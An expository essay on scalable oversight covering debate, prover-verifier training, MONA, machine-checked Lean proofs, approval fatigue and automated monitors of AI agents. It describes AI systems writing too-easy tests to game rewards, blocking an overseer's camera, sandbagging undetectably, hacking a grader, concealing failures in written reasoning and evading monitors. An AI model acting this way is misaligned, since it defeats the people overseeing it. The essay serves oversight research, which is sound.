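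The same calculation works for any set of answers. GPT-4 judged 500 Blocksworld plans for Stechly and colleagues. Of all the plans, 31% were correct, compared with 67% of those GPT-4 accepted. That is an improvement of 36 percentage points, about half of the 69 points possible. For graph colouring, 24% of all the colourings were correct but only 17% of those GPT-4 accepted, so an overseer would have done better to pick a colouring at random than to pick one GPT-4 had accepted.

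Song and colleagues found that, with suitable scoring methods, the relative gap grows with the computation used to train a model. The gap also depends on the task. They found essentially none on factual questions, where a model that can't produce the right answer can't recognise it either. On small Sudoku puzzles, which are easy to check, only the largest models gained much. When a model was trained repeatedly on its own selected answers, the gap nearly vanished after a few rounds.

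Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues studied a related problem in 2025. A model that answers a question many times often gives at least one correct answer, but a checker may fail to pick it out. They combined many weak checkers, giving more weight to those they estimated to be more accurate. Llama 3.3 70B generated the answers, and no checker had more than 70 billion parameters. The combined checkers picked a correct answer 87.7% of the time on average across tests of reasoning and mathematics. OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger model, scored 86.7% with one answer per question.

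Running so many checkers takes a lot of computation, so they also trained a 400-million-parameter network to imitate the combined score. It kept 98.7% of the accuracy and used up to 99.97% less computation for checking. As with the chess networks, this saving comes after extensive preparation. The models generating the answers were not trying to deceive the checkers.

### Weak judges of stronger systems

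Debate is meant for cases where the planner might try to deceive its checker. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested it on questions about short stories. Two language models that could read the story argued for different answers, and a judge who couldn't read it chose between them. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker language models did so 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

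These judges lacked information that the debaters had. An overseer of a planner is more likely to have the whole plan but lack the skill to evaluate it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both situations later in 2024, with weaker language models judging stronger ones on reading, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. They compared debate with letting the judge answer alone and with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong.

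Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer at random. They were also more accurate with debate than alone when they couldn't see the text. When the judges had all the information but were less capable than the debaters, debate helped only sometimes. Stronger debaters made the judges more accurate, though by less than in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

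People's existing beliefs can also affect their judgements. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical views judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate made them up to about ten percentage points more accurate than consultancy did.

None of these trials shows what happens as the difference in ability keeps growing. Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to estimate this in 2025 by treating oversight as a game between a guard and a stronger opponent. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A player whose rating is $D$ points higher has an expected score of

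$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}},$$

which is about 91% for a lead of 400 points. They then worked out how ratings in four oversight games rise with general ability. The games were a debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a war game in which the guard oversees an adviser.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" also considers a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one, and so on. Every stage has to succeed, so four stages with a 90% chance each give only a 66% chance that the whole chain works. Adding stages makes each difference in ability smaller but gives the chain more chances to fail. For a total difference of 400 Elo points, the estimated success rates are 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the code search and 9.4% for the war game. The code search is the closest of the four to checking a plan.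 The rates depend on each game's rules and on the fitted curves, so they are only a rough guide to how an overseer would do against a real planner.

### Training planners to stay checkable

A developer can also train the planner so that a weak checker can follow it. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2024 with school mathematics problems. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learned to tell whether they were correct. The researchers rewarded the prover in a helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in a sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it. They then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

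Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time also became better at judging the helpful solutions, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgements. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the method also produces a model that is good at misleading people. Making the helpful prover clearer limited its accuracy, which improved only about half as much as that of a model trained purely for correct answers. That model's solutions had become harder for people to check.

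Checking single solutions doesn't help if the planner spreads a trick over several steps, none of which looks wrong. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this in 2025 with a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action at time $t$ for everything that follows:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

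MONA rewards the agent at each step only with $r_t + A(s_t, a_t)$, where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $A$ is the overseer's approval of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The overseer may consider the future when deciding whether to approve, but the agent gains nothing from a step that sets up a later trick unless the overseer also approves of that step.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, earning a reward if the program passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were too easy, and its programs got worse while its rewards rose. With MONA, it earned lower rewards but wrote better programs. In another experiment, a robot in a grid world earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera was supposed to stop it after the first. Ordinary training taught the robot to block the camera with a box, whereas MONA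 taught it to push one box as intended.

The agent also loses good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise, just as a chess student would lose good sacrifices if the coach rewarded only the ones he understood. How much it loses depends on the overseer's foresight. By the copying argument, an overseer who always knew the right next step could make the plan itself, and in Bäckström and Jonsson's 3-SAT problems even judging the first step is as hard as solving the formula. MONA therefore works best where the overseer can roughly judge a step's value and the agent is better at carrying it out. It doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step.

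### Is checking easier in general?

People who are hopeful about oversight often argue that checking is easier than generating almost everywhere. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued this in December 2022. His examples included NP problems, sports, academic research and consumer products, where a buyer can compare two phones without being able to build either. Paul Christiano had argued earlier that year that checking is much easier than generating in nearly all fields of research.

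John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued the same month that checking something isn't always easier than producing it. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. The gap is less extreme in planning, where an agent that breaks down "pay the supplier" according to the rules may easily produce a valid list of actions, but an overseer who sees only the list must solve an NP-complete problem to check it.

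In both examples, the generator can pick an answer it understands, while the checker must handle any answer submitted. If a problem has only one correct answer, anyone who can find it can check a proposal by comparing the two, so checking can't be much harder than finding the answer. This argument fails when there are many correct answers, because a proposal may differ from the checker's own answer and still be right. The generator can often remove this difficulty by giving the checker more information. For example, a programmer who knows that a program halts within a million steps can say so, and the checker can run it for that many steps. Likewise, the agent can record how it broke down the task.

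Wentworth's practical argument is harder to answer. In a 2024 essay on where his views differ from Christiano's, he suggested that many everyday products have serious flaws that buyers never notice, so makers have little reason to fix them. A buyer finds out within days that a phone's battery is weak, but may never find out that its case contains a harmful chemical, and comparing phones on battery life won't reveal it.

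An overseer could use a second AI system to look for flaws in a plan. The overseer would then only have to confirm the flaws it points out, which is easier than finding them. This works for flaws such as an illegal move or a weak battery. It doesn't work for the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano found, because neither side of a debate can locate the flaw in them.

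## What deployed systems show about the cost of checking

Most of the experiments on planners and checkers used games, puzzles or questions with known answers. In 2026, AI systems also produced large amounts of unchecked work that people wanted to rely on. Mathematics is the simplest case, because a program can do most of the checking.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, which Wiles took about a year to repair. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of the repaired proof in Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, this took 11 days and produced 29,511 theorems in 13 million lines of code. Compiling and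 checking the code from scratch takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores.

Writing the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took about 45 times as long, in elapsed time, as checking it. The ratio is rough because the agents that wrote the proof ran on different hardware from the checker. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that they generated about six billion tokens (words or parts of words). The ratio also leaves out the centuries that people spent looking for a proof. The agents only had to turn a known argument into a form that software could check, but until recently that was the laborious part. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years.

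The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents that formalized the classification in Lean, a proof-checking program. The work took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines. The agents had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, uses a different argument. Referees had let these problems through, so Lean checked the proof more strictly than they did, and faster.

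On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean that he had produced with Claude. It came with a four-page note and no paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Sutherland (2026) lists the checks he ran that day in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean compiled all 175,187 files without errors. Sutherland then exported the finished proof to a 62-gigabyte file and ran other checkers on it. One took 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads, and another took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. Checking the exported file is fast partly because it already contains the routine steps that Lean had to search for when compiling the original code.

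A proof can still take a lot of work to check if it requires the checker to carry out a long computation, as can the plan whose second step is "run this program". One of Sutherland's checkers reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files for this reason, and accepted them once he raised the limit.

These proofs were much easier to check than the certificates for optimal plans, which grow with the planner's search. A mathematical proof leaves out the routes that failed, so a longer search doesn't necessarily make it longer. Five days after the release, a group at Anthropic posted a version of this proof that was roughly 230 times shorter, at about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six checkers accepted it in a five-hour run.

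People also have to trust the checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that during 2026 AI models found several bugs in Lean's kernel, the small component that checks every proof, and in other checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to, but built con-leche, the checker that took just over three minutes. It comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent.

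### Whether the formal statement means what people intended

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, lists four things to check about a Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the theorem in words, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the formal statement, and whether the proof is valid. Programs can check the last three, but someone has to read the formal statement to check the first.

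Buzzard gives a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it lets $a$, $b$ and $c$ be any of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. This mistake does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement. Mistakes in intermediate steps also do little harm. On the last day of the Fermat run, one agent approved a lemma that was false as written, and another found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove it. If the agents had missed it, they would have lost time, but the proof of the theorem would still have been sound.

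A mistake that makes the main statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately introduced one into a statement of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so $6 - 20$ is 0. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that two primes add up to the target with a subtraction of this kind. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy the new requirement for every even target from 6 upward. All six checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is true, but it is no longer Goldbach's conjecture.

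How much a person has to read depends on the definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge proved is

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \ne 1,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \ldots\} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Re}(s) = \tfrac12.$$

The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis takes one line because Mathlib, Lean's main library, already defines the zeta function $\zeta$. Experts had vetted both the definition and the statement, so the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) could certify, one day after the release, that the statement and the proof were both correct. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of new definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions for the 26 exceptional groups, and he thinks the best evidence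 that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. Still, all the new definitions together make up only about one in 7,700 lines of the code.

Sometimes the code and the paper are about different results. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of those cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and that OpenAI had never said it did. One paper proves a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its code proves only a corollary.

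Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, make a different objection. OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, and published it as both a paper and Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that the code proves a weaker version of one of the paper's lemmas, using a different method. The code passing Lean's check therefore doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct. They also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this limit applies to procedures that must work for every text, so people can still compare an individual statement with its translation.

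The objection is right about the paper, but it doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, which is true whichever lemmas the code used, provided the final Lean statement is the intended one. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, agrees that wrongly coded statements are a bigger worry than bugs in Lean, and expects people to read the proofs and fix them where necessary, which will take time. On 20 November Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, whereas several without one had failed. But most of these certificates were only weeks or months old.

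An overseer faces the same problem when a planner produces a plan with a summary in ordinary language. VAL can confirm that the plan reaches the formal goal, but not that the summary describes the plan or that the formal goal is what the overseer wanted.

Checking also doesn't bring understanding. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write an explanation of the Riemann proof for mathematicians. By 22 November it was 265 pages long but still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to reconstruct the ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has checked but calls doing so an appeal to authority, and won't claim to know that a theorem is true before studying its proof. An overseer can do without this understanding if they only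 need to know whether a plan works, but probably not if they have to adapt the plan when conditions change.

### Work that people have to review

Most work has no formal statement for a program to check. OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each of the 722 results. A referee who needed one working week per paper would take about 15 years to read them all.

Such a load can grow quickly, as it has at the theoretical computer science conference STOC. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), by the conference's programme committee, puts the number of submissions to each of the two previous editions at about 800. In November 2026 the public list for 2027 had 1,665. The committee believes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and it now requires a video in which an author explains the work, to test whether the author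 understands it. A Lean proof would not show that, and even if every paper came with one, the committee would still have to choose which papers deserve a place.

Confirming a software flaw can take much less work than fixing it. A good report includes an input that makes the program misbehave, which serves as a certificate that the program's maintainer can check in minutes. To fix the flaw, the maintainer has to change the code without breaking anything that other people rely on, and no single test can confirm this for every way the program is used. Users then have to install the new version. A maintainer who gets 100 genuine reports may therefore have more work than one who gets 100 reports of which only five are genuine, because quick tests can rule out the other 95.

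Mathematicians also find that confirming a proof is different from being able to use it. Lean accepted the Fermat proof within days, but by Claude's own assessment, Mathlib could not take it in its present form. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and moving to a newer version of Lean meant changing 7,620 of the 29,511 files. Mathlib also had more than 2,600 contributions waiting in mid-2026, and its maintainers expect contributors to understand everything an AI wrote for them.

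*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model of this kind of backlog. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and falls much more slowly, if at all. Companies therefore have a reason to use unchecked results when automation is cheap but verification is expensive. Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of reviewers to shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that AI now takes over. They warn against using AI to check AI, since two systems may miss the same errors.

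The model is theoretical, and the year's mathematics contradicts one of its assumptions. Programs checked tens of millions of lines in hours, and human time was a bottleneck only for reading the statements. The model fits better where nobody can specify the goal precisely. Its warning about shared blind spots applies to an AI model that gives an opinion on another model's work, but much less to an exact checker that an AI helped write, provided the checker comes with its own proof.

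People who approve an agent's actions one at a time have less to read at once, but their checks can still fail, according to research reviewed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than its user can follow. Users see so many permission requests that they stop reading them carefully, which is known as approval fatigue. Experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

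Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in a thousand is harmful. A user who approves everything would be right 99.9% of the time but would approve about one harmful request a week. In daily work, this user would look almost the same as a careful one.

Mitchell and colleagues also draw on a paradox that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. They recommend training, rotating reviewers, and interfaces that slow people down at important moments. They base their argument on earlier studies, many of them about other kinds of automation, and don't measure how many harmful actions reviewers of AI agents miss. But the protocols that reduce a judge's work to a single step all assume that the judge gets that step right, so their guarantees would fail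 if a tired person approved by habit.

### Monitors that watch agents at work

Developers also use automated monitors, which read an agent's actions and written reasoning and flag anything suspicious. Some kinds of bad behaviour leave little evidence in either.

Suppose an agent deliberately does worse work on some tasks without saying so. It completes 16% of a set of coding tasks under one description and only 10% of matched tasks under another. An overseer can't detect this from a single run, because the agent fails 84% of the tasks even under the first description. Comparing success rates over many runs can reveal the difference, but this evaluates the agent's policy as a whole instead of each action.

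However, an overseer would have to grade about 490 results under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size at the 5% significance level, if the results were independent. The overseer also has to suspect which description matters, since nobody can run matched tests for every way a task might vary.

A developer may also argue that its models could do little harm even if the monitors missed something. That margin of safety shrinks as models improve, even if the monitors stay just as good. An argument based on checking depends instead on how many harmful actions the checks catch.

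Some of Anthropic's monitors use tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, so they don't have to rely on what the agent writes or does, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). These tools are a practical development of the probes that found future moves inside chess networks. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its activity into text is proving workable. The team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Like a Lean statement, a translation can be clear and still fail to match the original, and there is no library of vetted meanings for a network's activations comparable to Mathlib. An overseer can test a translation by changing the activity and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the text suggests it should.

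When monitoring fails, investigators can use plan recognition afterwards to try to work out the agent's goal. Suppose an agent taking a test breaks into the computer that grades it. By the time they investigate, it is too late to stop the break-in, and its purpose may still be hard to identify. The agent may have been trying to learn how the grading works or to steal the answers, and both goals can require many of the same steps, just as two robots with different destinations can start along the same row of the grid. Investigators can also read any reasoning and messages the agent wrote, but these help only as far as they reflect what drove its behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' written reasoning did not reflect what drove their behaviour, or their reports concealed failures.

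A monitor's success rate is the number of failures it caught divided by all the failures that happened, including those nobody noticed, so the number caught isn't enough to calculate it. A month without alarms may mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor couldn't detect what they did wrong. The known cases are also a biased sample, since failures that leave obvious traces are more likely to be discovered.

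Biologists who count animals they can't all see have a partial solution. Suppose two monitors work independently, one catches $a$ real failures, the other catches $b$, and $c$ of these are the same. The estimated total is then

$$N = \frac{ab}{c}.$$

If the monitors catch 40 and 30 failures, with 12 in common, the estimate is 100 failures in total. Together they have caught 58, so about 42 have escaped. But if both monitors read the same written reasoning, they will tend to catch the same failures and miss the same ones. If they had 24 failures in common instead of 12, the estimate would fall to 50, of which they had caught 46. The monitoring would look much better because they had the same weaknesses.
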